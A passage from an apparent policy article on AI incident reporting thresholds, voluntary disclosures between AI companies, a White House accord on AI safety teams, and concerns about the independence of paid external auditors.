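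A high threshold saves companies from reporting trivial faults, but it also lets near misses go unreported, and those are the incidents other developers could learn from with the least harm. The July attack did little direct damage, yet OpenAI's disclosure of it led Anthropic to search its records, where it found three incidents involving its own models. These laws did not require that disclosure, and without it Anthropic might not have searched.

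The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, according to *What's In A Name?* by the law firm Arnold & Porter. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported on 3 December in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

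The auditors could give outsiders a regular view of companies that used to choose when to let outsiders in. But the companies will hire the auditors, who may face the same pressure as METR to keep their access and may also depend on the fees. The auditors could also start work a month before the minimum standards are due, with no agreed standard for judging companies.
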